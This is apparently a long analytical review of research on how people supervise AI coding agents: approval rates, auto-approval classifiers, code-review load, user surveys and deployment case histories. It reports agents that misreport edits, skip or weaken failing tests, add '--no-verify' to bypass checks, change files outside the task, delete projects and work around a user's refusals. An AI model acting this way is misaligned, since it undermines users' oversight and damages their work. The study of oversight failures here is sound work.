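The heaviest users may also have differed from the others from the start. The auto-approval figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by February had averaged more than four a day. Anthropic adds that manual approval was the default, so part of the change may come from people adjusting the settings to suit their preferences as they learned the product.

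Some of the supervision comes from the agent. AI Agent Economy's *Claude Code Auto Mode* reports that Claude Code stops to ask for clarification twice as often as people interrupt it. These questions save human attention because nobody has to watch for the right moment to step in. But like any check that depends on the agent's uncertainty, they miss its confident mistakes.

Of the actions that Anthropic examined, 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. At that rate, the software team's agent would take one or two irreversible actions a day, which the engineer could easily review if the team could identify them beforehand. However, reversibility depends partly on backups, which may not appear in a record of the action. The same rate would also mean 8,000 irreversible actions in every million.

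### The "deployment overhang"

Anthropic also argues that models could handle more autonomy than people give them, and calls the gap a "deployment overhang". Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns in Claude Code, measured at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. They grew smoothly, without jumps when new models came out. Anthropic infers that better models can't fully explain the increase, and that existing models could already work for longer.

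Smooth growth is weak evidence for this, because people switch to new models gradually, so better models would also produce a smooth curve. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effects of three model releases at a software company, but couldn't, partly because developers took up each model over several months. Also, the longest turns are only one in a thousand, and the median turn stayed at about 45 seconds.

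Anthropic's other evidence comes from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that a Claude model could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, far longer than even the longest turns. Anthropic warns, in a passage that Ftrain quotes, that the two figures aren't directly comparable. METR measures how long a task would take a person, not how long the model runs, and it tests models in an idealised setting where nobody interrupts and mistakes have no consequences.

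METR's figure is also the length of task that a model completes half the time. A team would want a much higher success rate before leaving an agent alone with customer data. Some overhang probably exists for work like the software team's 150 harmless actions, but these data are only evidence about an overhang in what models can do, not in what they can do reliably.

### Why 97 per cent approval doesn't prove inattention

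Anthropic takes the 97 per cent approval rate in its August 2026 data as a sign that many users click through permission prompts by reflex. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* gives an earlier figure of 93 per cent, so the refusal rate has more than halved. This could be because users read the prompts less carefully or because the agent proposes fewer bad actions.

The approval rate can't distinguish a careful reviewer from a careless one. If a share *p* of requests is dangerous, and a person refuses a share *q* of the dangerous requests and a share *f* of the harmless ones, the overall refusal rate is

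p·q + (1 − p)·f

Suppose 2 per cent of requests are dangerous, as on the software team. One engineer catches all of them and refuses 1 per cent of the harmless ones. Another catches 14 per cent of the dangerous requests and refuses 2.8 per cent of the harmless ones. Both engineers approve 97 per cent of all requests.

Inattention is likely given the evidence from outside the usage records, especially Anthropic's experiment, in which testers approved most of the planted dangerous commands. It would help if the records also showed how long people take to answer, since nobody reads a complicated command in half a second, and whether the commands they refuse are mostly risky ones.

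Anthropic contrasts the 3 per cent of prompts that Claude Code users refuse with the 39 per cent of plans they reject. Users are clearly willing to say no. The difference suggests that reviewing plans is a better use of their time, because they change the agent's course about once in every two or three plans, compared with once in 33 prompts. It doesn't measure how much more carefully they read plans, because rejecting a plan often just means wanting a different approach, while refusing a command usually means that something is wrong with it. Users who ask for a plan have also chosen to review one.

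Many users have set up rules to see fewer prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that allows some shell commands without asking. Anthropic says that 5 per cent allow every shell command and another 43 per cent allow an interpreter such as Python, which has much the same effect. It isn't clear whether these are percentages of all users, in which case almost everyone with a rule has effectively removed the approval step for shell commands, or only of users with rules, in which case about half have.

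At some point, 62 per cent of users had bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25 per cent of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. These figures are better evidence of excessive oversight than the approval rate, because they record people going out of their way to avoid being asked. However, they don't show what the agent was working on, so they can't distinguish reasonable uses, such as switching off prompts in a sandbox with nothing valuable in it, from reckless ones, such as doing so on a machine that holds the passwords to a live system.

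### Flagged sessions and extra pull requests

Anthropic compared flagged sessions and found serious unrequested harm in 6.3 per cent of those under manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those under auto mode. It doesn't say how many sessions each mode had in total or what share of them its safety systems flagged, and the result depends on both.

Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, and the systems flagged 100 manual sessions and 300 auto mode sessions. Serious harm would then have occurred in about six manual sessions and seven auto mode sessions. Auto mode's advantage disappears if the systems flag its sessions more than 2.6 times as often. That could happen, because auto mode lets the agent work longer, which gives it more opportunities to do something suspicious. But if auto mode sessions contain more actions, the same number of harmful sessions would mean a lower rate of harm per action.

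The grading model scored severity from 0 (a reversible change to a local file) to 10 (irreversible harm to a whole company). Anthropic counted scores of 7 or higher as serious, but found a gap at every level it tested.

Using a model as the grader may have favoured auto mode. The classifier in auto mode is also a language model, and if the grader makes similar mistakes, it will tend to miss the harmful actions that the classifier let through. The grader also had to determine whether a user who approved a command had asked for it. A user who reads a delete command and knowingly approves it has made a decision, even without typing the request. Anthropic reports neither a comparison with human graders nor the number of sessions, so the margin of error is unknown.

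The other claim is that auto mode users on the Team and Enterprise plans "ship about 25% more PRs". A PR, or pull request, is a set of code changes that a developer submits for checking before it joins the main version. Anthropic attributes the difference to fewer interruptions. But these users weren't assigned to auto mode at random, and enthusiastic adopters tend to be productive already. At the company that He and colleagues studied, early adopters of AI tools were nearly two standard deviations ahead of other developers before adopting them.

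One customer, the payroll company Gusto, adopted auto mode because tired engineers were bypassing permission checks entirely. The classifier has blocked at least one action in about 10 per cent of Gusto's sessions since mid-May. Anthropic offers this as evidence that the classifier is useful without slowing legitimate tasks. But a block rate, like an approval rate, doesn't distinguish dangerous actions from safe ones.

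### What 290 reports of damaged files add

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports about agents misusing access to people's files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Most came from GitHub, where developers store code and report faults. The reports cover 13 products, and more than half concern Claude Code or Codex. Of the 290 reports, 158 described actual harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness with no demonstrated effect yet. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and then reviewed the agent's labels.

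Human review was a factor in 105 of the reports. In 80, the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically, which users call "YOLO mode". In 31, the prompt didn't show the user what the command would do. Six reports involved both.

Approval prompts can be hard to understand. When a user asked Codex to replace a word in a file outside the project folder, it requested approval for a dense line of shell script that checked whether the file existed, changed it with `sed -i` and searched the result. Codex also offered not to ask again about `sed -i`. Accepting would have let it rewrite other files the same way. Shorter commands can be just as obscure. Approving a routine-looking request to run `python3 setup.py` permits whatever that script contains.

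Zhong and colleagues conclude that frequent, uninformative prompts drive users to allow everything. In one of their reports, a user of the coding tool Cursor switched off its deletion protection so that the agent could clear out duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 per cent of the project. But the label "auto-approved" means only that prompts were off. The claim that users switched them off because they were tired of answering hundreds of them is based partly on the researchers' interpretation and on earlier research into fatigue.

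The collection also can't show that auto-approval makes damage more likely. Auto-approval was a factor in 28 per cent of the reports, which is only slightly more than the 25 per cent of Claude Code's interactive sessions that start without approval prompts. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because they cover different products and periods, and a report may not mention how the user had set up the agent. People are also more likely to publish a dramatic loss than a small one.

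The reports are better evidence about what happens after a mistake. In 68 per cent of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened, so relying on agents to ask for help is a poor substitute for checking their work. Of the losses where the outcome was known, 40 per cent were at least partly permanent.

Zhong and colleagues propose asking people less often and about something easier to judge. Their system, YoloFS, holds an agent's changes in a separate layer so that the user can review the effects at the end and accept or discard them. It still asks before the agent reads something sensitive, such as a password, because nobody can undo a leak. In 112 routine tasks, it needed fewer answers from the user than the existing method, and the agent succeeded equally often. In 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and reversed the effects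 in eight, and YoloFS held those in the other three for the user to review. Somebody still has to read the accumulated changes, so part of the burden moves from the approval prompt to the final review.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

Software companies already have a final review, in which colleagues check a pull request before merging it. A study by He and colleagues examined how this review changed at a mid-sized company, using 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced that engineers should merge twice as many pull requests within a year. By the end of the study period, the company labelled about 90 per cent of new pull requests as written by AI. The average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025.

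The company's total grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The table combines this growth with the approximate share of pull requests that got each kind of review.

| | Before the surge | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests, with the earlier total set at 100 | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
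| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

Reviews with a written comment rose only slightly more than the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after the surge, while silent approvals per reviewer roughly doubled. This looks very much like a limit on reviewer capacity. The extra pull requests got either a quick approval or no human review, and the number with no human review rose about ninefold. The share that got an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. However, a silent approval can follow a careful reading, and an automated reviewer may already have made the comment a person would have written.

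He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it fell from 91 to 85 per cent. Because the number of pull requests also doubled, the average developer's unmerged pull requests rose from about two a month to nearly seven. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. After the researchers adjusted for how busy developers were, developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written pull request with a bug fix than with a new feature.

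There is therefore no sign of a sudden drop in quality. But the merge rate is a weak measure of quality when the review that decides it has become more lenient, and reversals don't capture security holes or code that is slowly becoming harder to maintain. He and colleagues had no data on defects or outages.

It is also uncertain how much of the doubling AI caused, since developers chose when to adopt the tools. In the comparison that He and colleagues prefer, which removes changes that affected everyone in the same month, the gain was 1.46 times at the level of use reached in April 2026. Two more cautious methods gave an average gain of 14 to 18 per cent with weak statistical support, though the researchers argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

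Review slowed some of the company's work. After the announcement, AI-written pull requests took about 20 per cent longer than others of similar size to get from the first human response to a merge. Among pull requests that got a written comment, the slowest tenth took more than about 63 hours from start to finish before the surge. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. But the company roughly doubled its output per developer, because it responded to the shortage of careful review by letting more code bypass human reviewers.

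### From more code to more software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked work past the pull request stage, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. The researchers matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same calendar week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. They estimated the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

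| Measure | Level after adoption, relative to no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The gain shrinks at almost every step. Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which code and human effort are poor substitutes for each other. Their estimated elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another, is 0.25. In a simple version with one stage, where code *X* and human effort *H* have equal weight, output is

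Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If code and human effort both start at 1, output is 1. Raising code to 2.8 without changing human effort raises output to only 1.24, and even unlimited code would raise it to no more than 1.26. Under these assumptions, improving the coding agent further would add little output unless people also had more time for their part of the work or needed less time to do it.

The model assumes that people are the bottleneck and estimates how severe it is, but it isn't based on observations of anybody waiting for a review. The largest fall, from 17.3 times the lines to 2.8 times the commits, comes before anyone submits a pull request, so colleagues' reviews can't explain it. Developers may be writing longer code or throwing more of it away. The fall between pull requests and releases could come from review, but also from testing, deciding what to build or finding that the extra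 code isn't worth releasing. A release can also contain more changes than it used to and still count as one.

The headline contrast, 180 per cent more commits but 30 per cent more releases, slightly overstates the gap. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, a summary from MIT, that the researchers didn't estimate an effect on releases for agents that work alone, because those agents can't release software directly. Without them, the gap is still large, with 140 per cent more commits and 30 per cent more releases.

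Eastwood calls human bottlenecks "the culprit", a stronger claim than the paper's, which is that the pattern is "consistent with" them. The paper's app store data suggest another limit. The number of new apps rose, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. Those apps had already passed whatever review their developers did, so the remaining problem was finding users or making the apps worth using.

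### Is review the constraint?

Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied Microsoft's rollout of these agents in early 2026. They compared engineers who used Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI in the second week of January with engineers who never used either, and used the second group's output to predict how many pull requests the first would have merged without the tools. The users merged 24 per cent more than predicted (95 per cent interval 14.5 to 33.7), and the increase showed no clear decline over four months. When the researchers repeated the analysis as if the rollout had happened the previous October, they found no effect, which makes it less likely that the users' output was already rising relative to the other engineers'.

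All of that extra code had passed whatever checks Microsoft requires before a merge. But the study didn't measure reviewers' workload or the quality of their reviews, so the rise could have come with fewer comments, as it did at He's company. The early adopters were also only part of the workforce, so their colleagues could absorb some additional reviews. If those reviews delayed other people's pull requests, the comparison group would have merged less, which would have made the result look better. The early adopters also chose to use the tools, and Microsoft sells one of them.

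Evidence from open-source projects is mixed. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), pull requests written by agents were merged faster on average than those written by people, the opposite of what He and colleagues found. Agents may get simpler tasks, or their pull requests may go unreviewed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests by people working with AI close without an explicit review. A fast merge can therefore mean that reviewers have time to spare or that they have stopped reviewing.

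*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, including prominent AI developers. The share of pull requests that a second person formally reviewed was typically about eight percentage points lower when AI had helped to write them. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36 per cent of their early 2024 level for pull requests written with AI. For the rest they had fallen to 46 per cent, even though people still reviewed about 80 per cent of those. This second decline could have occurred because AI-written code was taking reviewers' attention away from other work, or because pull requests had become longer, which would spread the same number of comments over more lines.

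Neither the study by He and colleagues nor the one by Demirer and colleagues shows that review is what limits how much software gets made. He and colleagues come closest to showing that people can't review twice as much code with the same care, but output at the company in their study grew anyway. Demirer and colleagues show that something after coding holds back releases, but not that it is review. Testing this would require giving randomly chosen teams extra time for review and measuring whether they release more.

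The software team can get a rough answer from its own records. If finished changes spend most of their time waiting for human review, another reviewer or a shorter queue should help. If reviewers approve them within minutes and the changes then wait weeks for a release, the delay is somewhere else, and the team should check whether reviewers are reading what they approve.

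## What users say about delegating and supervising

A usage record can show that someone approved a command, but not whether they read it, what they expected it to do or whether they wanted to be asked. Users can explain this themselves. They are less reliable about how often agents fail and whether their reviews catch problems, because they can't report failures they didn't notice.

### Complaints about agents

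For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities. They looked for *delegation failures*, in which an agent carries out a task in a way its user didn't expect or want. They excluded cases where the agent lacked the ability to do the task. They built a list of 23 kinds of failure, partly by hand and partly with a language model. A classifier then found 4,367 posts that described at least one failure, with 6,623 failures in total.

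| Group | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping and use of resources | 29.0% | Runs on without making progress |
| Adherence to instructions and plans | 26.8% | Departs from a plan the user approved |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | Reports an edit it never made |
| Limits of authority | 15.7% | Changes files outside the task |
| Social norms | 6.8% | Gives in to the user against the evidence |
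| Exposure of information | 2.5% | Reveals customers' names |
| Deceptive optimisation | 1.9% | Skips failing tests instead of fixing the code |

In 4.2 per cent of the failures, an agent took a consequential action without asking, and in 1.2 per cent an agent asked needlessly. These figures don't establish that too little oversight is the more common problem, because the second covers questions the agent chose to ask and may leave out complaints about permission prompts built into the product. Reddit posts also over-represent dramatic losses, as do the public reports that Zhong and colleagues collected.

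The second half of the study tested how well people remember failures. Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users, mostly software engineers and researchers, to describe a time when an agent had failed them. Only 36 described a specific delegation failure, and together they mentioned 14 of the 23 kinds. Each participant then read short scenarios about five kinds, and every kind was familiar to at least one participant. Of the 16 people who read about excessive flattery or apology, 13 had experienced it, though nobody had mentioned it unprompted.

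How often people recalled a failure had almost no correlation with how many of them had experienced it, and the same was true of how often the failure came up on Reddit. A manager who asks engineers what has gone wrong lately will therefore get a poor idea of which failures are common, and would do better to go through a list of possible failures with them.

### Severe failures that users expect to miss

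Participants rated each failure from 1 to 5 for how serious it was and how easy it would be to notice. They generally expected the failures they rated as more serious to be harder to notice. The rank correlation across the 23 kinds of failure was −0.61, where −1 would mean the two orders were exactly reversed.

Participants rated bypassing security controls the most severe on average, at 4.24, followed by exposing information at 4.14. Taking consequential actions without asking, giving helper agents too much power and reporting work that never happened were also severe and hard to notice. Asking needless questions scored only 1.93 for severity, but participants judged a single scenario rather than 150 such questions a day.

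A team can't always rely on people to step in, because some problems are hard to see. Flattery and needless questions are easy to notice in an agent's replies. But if an agent adds `--no-verify` to a command to skip the checks that normally run before it saves code, the code itself will look the same. A rule that blocks this option works even if nobody is watching. Agents also sometimes misreport what they did, so a reviewer needs a log that the surrounding software wrote, not the agent's own summary.

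The ratings measure what people expect to notice, not what they do notice, and only 14 to 17 people rated each kind of failure. Inexperience also explains part of the pattern. People who hadn't experienced a failure but thought it plausible rated it 0.60 points more severe and 0.48 points harder to notice than people who had. The share of raters with experience ranged from 7 per cent for the least familiar kind to 88 per cent for the most familiar, which could account for about half a point of severity. Average severity varied by 2.4 points across the 23 kinds, so inexperience is probably not the main reason some failures seemed worse than others.

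### Delegating again after a failure

People who had experienced a failure were more willing to keep delegating than people who had only imagined it. The difference was 0.87 points on the five-point scale when the second group thought the failure plausible. Mittal and colleagues compare this difference to a finding about risky choices, that people give a risk more weight when they read about it than when they learn about it from experience. Bypassing security controls was an unusually strong deterrent, with an average willingness to keep delegating of 2.14.

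A less reassuring explanation is that the study recruited people who use agents often, so anyone who had quit for good because of a failure was unlikely to take part. Among the remaining users, experiencing failures could be associated with being willing to delegate even if the same failures had made many others quit. The result is evidence that some users keep using agents after a failure, but it can't show how many stop.

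Continuing to delegate after a failure can still mean more work for the user. One participant's agent had changed more than it should, so they discarded its changes and redid the fix by hand. They rated the failure only slightly serious and were somewhat likely to delegate again, but they now read every change before saving it.

Of the longer-term remedies that experienced users proposed, 36 per cent were new instructions to the agent, the most common type. People who had only imagined a failure were more likely to suggest changing what the agent was permitted to do. Instructions are easier to change than permissions but weaker, since agents ignored an explicit instruction in 13 per cent of the failures on Reddit. Experienced users also favoured checking by hand, but this takes up the attention that delegation was supposed to save.

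### Shortcuts in supervision

Developers who know that agents fail still don't check everything. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu investigated why in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). They held hour-long interviews with 17 developers in July and August 2025. All three researchers and 12 of the developers worked at Microsoft.

Developers did much of their supervising before the agent started. They wrote standing instructions and lists of forbidden actions, agreed on a plan with the agent and divided the work into small pieces. They rarely watched the agent while it worked, perhaps because the pieces were small enough to check afterwards. Stepping in midway didn't always help. One developer found that redirecting the agent didn't get it back on track, so they had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

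Most of the discussion was about reviewing finished code. Developers found it slow because they hadn't written the code, and because every correction could change something else and force them to read it all again. They used four shortcuts to save time.

The first was to treat the plan as an accurate account of what the agent had done. One developer read the plan, objected to anything they didn't like and said of the rest, "I don't care what it does in between." This works only if the agent follows the plan. In 11.5 per cent of the failures that Mittal and colleagues found, the agent departed from the expected course of work, such as an approved plan.

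Developers also treated passing tests as proof that code was correct. One argued that if people took full responsibility for the tests, nobody would need to read the code. That is a reasonable goal for a small program with a complete specification. But tests can miss defects, as they did in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, and an agent that writes or edits its own tests can make them too easy.

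Another shortcut was to skim the changes, or the agent's summary of them, for anything odd. Developers also trusted agents more in areas they knew little about. One had shipped a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line and thought the code "looked legit", but admitted they weren't qualified to judge code in that language. Another developer gave the same prompt to two agents and trusted the answer more when they agreed, although two agents can make the same mistake.

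Dhanorkar and colleagues see these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, because nobody can fully inspect everything an agent does. Developers also used them selectively. One read every line of code that would join a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. The interviews show how these developers justified their shortcuts, but not how many mistakes they missed as a result. The participants were also experienced users at well-funded companies, and they gave their agents fairly small tasks.

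### Answers to permission requests

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked specifically about permission requests. They interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then used the answers to design a survey. Of the 115 survey respondents, 107 answered the questions about permissions.

Of those 107, 48 per cent said they read requests carefully, 34 per cent said they skimmed them and 21 per cent said they approved by default. When asked a different question, 70 per cent said they paid close attention to permissions. The gap shows how much people's claims to be careful depend on the wording of the question. Neither figure measures whether people catch dangerous requests. In experiments, people stopped between 14 and 60 per cent of the actions they should have refused.

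About three quarters of respondents said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64 per cent did so when a request was unexpected. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee with a three-hour deadline said they read nothing, tested the result and shipped it.

Salerno and colleagues conclude that software shouldn't treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because they may only reflect fatigue or a deadline. The approval service HumanLayer learns from past approvals, so it risks treating them this way.

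Nearly all respondents (98 per cent) were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds, but 62 per cent would never grant access to sensitive data. Fifty-six per cent would never grant administrator rights, and 23 per cent would never let an agent delete anything. The first two answers conflict if a team lets agents read all files freely, because an agent can obtain a password just by reading a file. A team that allows this therefore needs an exception for files that hold secrets.

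Two interviewees described problems that a list of permitted actions doesn't solve. One gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project. The agent also changed other projects, which its permissions allowed but the task didn't include. Another interviewee refused several of an agent's requests while debugging. The agent then stopped asking and continued with a different method, and the user couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. Salerno and colleagues suggest that users should be able to distinguish between refusing one action ("don't read my password file") and ruling out a whole approach ("don't do anything that needs my password").

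### Careful with code, less careful with actions

A developer may read code line by line and still approve commands at a glance. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed developers in August and September 2026, asking each about both habits. They kept 203 of 583 responses after removing duplicates, incomplete answers and suspiciously fast ones.

| Developer's account of reviewing the agent's code | Number | Often approve at least one kind of action without close review |
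|---|---|---|
| Carefully review most or all of it | 105 | 61% |
| Review less of it carefully | 97 | 67% |

The survey asked developers how often they approved seven kinds of agent action without close review. They were least likely to do this when the agent wanted to read secrets or other sensitive files (21 per cent often did) and most likely when it wanted access to the internet and outside services (36 per cent). Some of these approvals may be sensible, for example when the agent is working in a sandbox.

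Developers who review code carefully therefore don't always review approval requests carefully, but the two habits may still be related. The difference between 61 and 67 per cent could easily be chance, but the sample is too small to rule out a larger difference. If 67 per cent is correct for the second group, the true figure for careful reviewers could be between about 45 and 74 per cent. Developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what changed in the code, were also less likely to approve four of the riskier kinds of action without close review. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check, whereas to judge an approval request they have to predict what a command will do. They propose showing which files or resources an action would change before asking for approval.

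Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70 per cent said they often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who knew of none. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers working on safety-critical systems also reported approving six of the seven kinds of action without close review more often than other developers did. People who know more about the risks may be more willing to admit to skimming, or they may receive more approval requests, which the survey didn't count. In either case, telling engineers about past incidents is unlikely to be enough to ensure close review.

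The freedom developers gave their agents varied more by developer than by activity. Consistent differences between developers explained 28 per cent of the variation in autonomy ratings, while differences between activities such as testing and planning explained 2 per cent. Two engineers on the same team may therefore set very different limits for their agents unless the team agrees on shared ones. Developers who gave agents more freedom didn't compensate by examining requests more closely, and often reported examining them less.

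The most common reason developers gave for intervening was that the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction (65 per cent). Only 34 per cent said they intervened because it was about to run a risky command. The rise in interruptions among experienced Claude Code users may therefore have more to do with getting the right result than with preventing harm.

Most developers (83 per cent) said agents had reduced their workload, but 63 per cent found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding. Half sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. These answers are better evidence of how the work feels than of how much time it saves. Wu and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which experienced developers believed AI tools had sped them up, although they took 19 per cent longer when using them.

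### What people want to hand over and what they want to keep

Wu and colleagues also asked what would persuade developers to give agents more autonomy. Of 175 answers, 66 per cent mentioned reliability, and 59 per cent mentioned limits on what the agent can do, a clear view of what it is doing, or a way to undo its mistakes. A better model can provide reliability, but the other three depend largely on the software around it.

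Outside software, *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before. Each person judged nine of the study's 45 scenarios, one chosen at random from each of nine areas of life, so each scenario received about 58 judgements.

People were more willing to delegate communication and travel than mental health, physical health or professional work. They wanted more automation when they trusted the agent, had used AI for that task before or expected to save money. Privacy concerns varied widely between areas of life, but after controlling for other factors, they didn't predict how much automation people wanted.

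The survey also asked how far the AI should lead when it works with a person. People who wanted it to lead more also wanted more automation, which is unsurprising because the two questions overlap. In their own words, many participants wanted the AI to do much of the work while a person stayed involved, supervised it or made the final decision. Shao and colleagues' earlier audit of 844 work tasks, which Wheeler and colleagues discuss, found that workers most often preferred an equal partnership with AI. For nearly half the tasks, they wanted more human control than experts thought technically necessary.

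Users can want the final say without wanting an agent to ask them about every step. Someone booking a holiday might be happy to approve the itinerary and price once, without confirming every search. People may also mean different things by control. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer*, compared 698 discussion threads from two new Reddit communities. In a community for people who run their own agents, human control mostly meant permissions and limits on actions. In a community about a social network for AI agents, it was more about trust, identity and responsibility for what agents post. A survey that asks only whether people want "human control" wouldn't distinguish between these wishes.

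Wheeler and colleagues found that people wanted less automation when they feared it would make an activity less fulfilling. This reluctance to delegate doesn't depend on whether the agent makes mistakes. A long record of reliable work might persuade an engineer to stop approving test runs, but it gives someone who enjoys keeping a journal no reason to delegate the writing. That person would lose the enjoyment even if the agent wrote every entry perfectly, so choosing not to use the agent isn't necessarily disuse.

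## Case histories of early deployment and of too many alerts

Case histories follow an organisation over months or years as it withdraws a system, restores it or gives it more freedom, which surveys and short experiments rarely capture. They can establish that something happens and often why the people involved think it happened. They are poor evidence of how often it happens, because a company that installs a chatbot and keeps it without trouble rarely makes the news. Suppose 1,000 companies install a chatbot and 50 later reverse the decision. If reporters cover half of the reversals and one in 100 of the uneventful installations, reversals make up 72 per cent of the news stories but 5 per cent of the installations.

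### Commonwealth Bank's voice bot

In 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia used an AI voice bot only to triage incoming calls, so the bot had few ways to do damage. The bank took a larger risk when it decided how many people it still needed. In July it told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 jobs and that it planned to replace 45 of them with the bot, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*.

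The bank's evidence was a fall in calls, which Digital Watch's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after union pressure* puts at 2,000 a week. That seems too few to justify cutting 45 jobs. Forty-five full-time employees on a 38-hour week work 1,710 hours, so each avoided call would have to save 51 minutes of staff time. The bot may also have shortened the calls it passed on, but the published figure doesn't include that.

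Staff described the opposite trend. In the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains*, members reported that call volumes were rising, managers were scrambling to offer overtime and team leaders were answering phones. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

In August, after a three-week review, the bank decided to keep the 45 jobs and offered the affected staff the choice of staying, moving to another role or leaving voluntarily. Crozier (2025), in *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*, quotes the bank's admission that its first assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". The bank also confirmed to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, that it had been wrong to decide it no longer needed the jobs. The reversal did not change the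 bot's authority over calls.

The bank therefore blamed its own estimate of how many people it needed, not a loss of trust in the bot. It also conceded that workloads had increased, according to *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025), an Investing.com summary of a report in the *Australian Financial Review*. Its chief executive, Matt Comyn, said it had apologised to staff. The extra work probably gave the bank a reason to keep its staff, and the public dispute a reason to admit the mistake within weeks instead of quietly hiring replacements later.

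The two sides still disagree about whether the bot reduced calls, and both could be right. The bot may have handled 2,000 calls a week while customers made 3,000 more than before. To find out, the bank could have let a random share of callers bypass the bot for a month and compared how much staff time each group needed. It could also have kept all 45 people during that month, since cancelling a trial is much easier than reversing redundancies.

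### Klarna's promise of a human

Klarna, a Swedish buy-now-pay-later company, had its chatbots handle whole conversations with customers. According to TechSpot, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the chatbots handled two-thirds of customer service conversations within a month of launch and did the work of 700 employees. Klarna also stopped hiring for more than a year while it developed its AI.

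These figures measure the quantity of the chatbots' work, not its quality, and may be misleading even about quantity. If two-thirds of the conversations took the work of 700 people, the remaining third should have needed about 350. Yet in 2025 Klarna was still paying outside firms for what Siemiatkowski called "the few thousand human agents". Some of those agents may have worked part-time or done other tasks, but the chatbots had probably taken the shorter and simpler conversations. A company that judges a chatbot by its share of conversations can therefore overestimate how much more work it could take over.

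In May 2025, Siemiatkowski said that Klarna had given too much weight to cost when organising its customer service, and that this had led to "lower quality". Klarna started recruiting people again so that customers could always speak to a person. According to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*, the company was testing a group of remote employees and hoped that such staff would eventually replace its outsourced agents.

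Klarna was therefore planning to keep its chatbots and replace one group of people with another. Siemiatkowski denied that this was a reversal on AI and described it as a shift in priorities (Mousicos, 2025, *Klarna Reverses AI Customer Service Overhaul*). The boundary did change in one respect, because customers could now insist on a person. A conversation can therefore reach a person even when the chatbot is confidently wrong, provided the customer notices a problem.

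Siemiatkowski attributed the change to quality and concern for the brand. The brand concern involves customers' trust in Klarna rather than employees' trust in an AI they work with. His remark about quality is his judgment rather than a measurement. Publicity may also have played a part, because he had spent years presenting Klarna as an AI-first company, and a promise of human service also attracts attention.

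Ivanova (2025), in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*, connects Klarna's reversal to an IBM survey in which only about one in four AI projects delivered the promised return. The survey gives an estimate of how common disappointing returns are, which a single case can't. But a project can miss its financial target without any visible failure, so the survey doesn't show that such failures lead companies to abandon AI.

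### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI restricted a model's freedom after failures and then partly restored it. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an internal model that was designed to work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI allowed limited internal use of the model, with monitoring, and relied on sandboxes and checks of individual actions to contain it.

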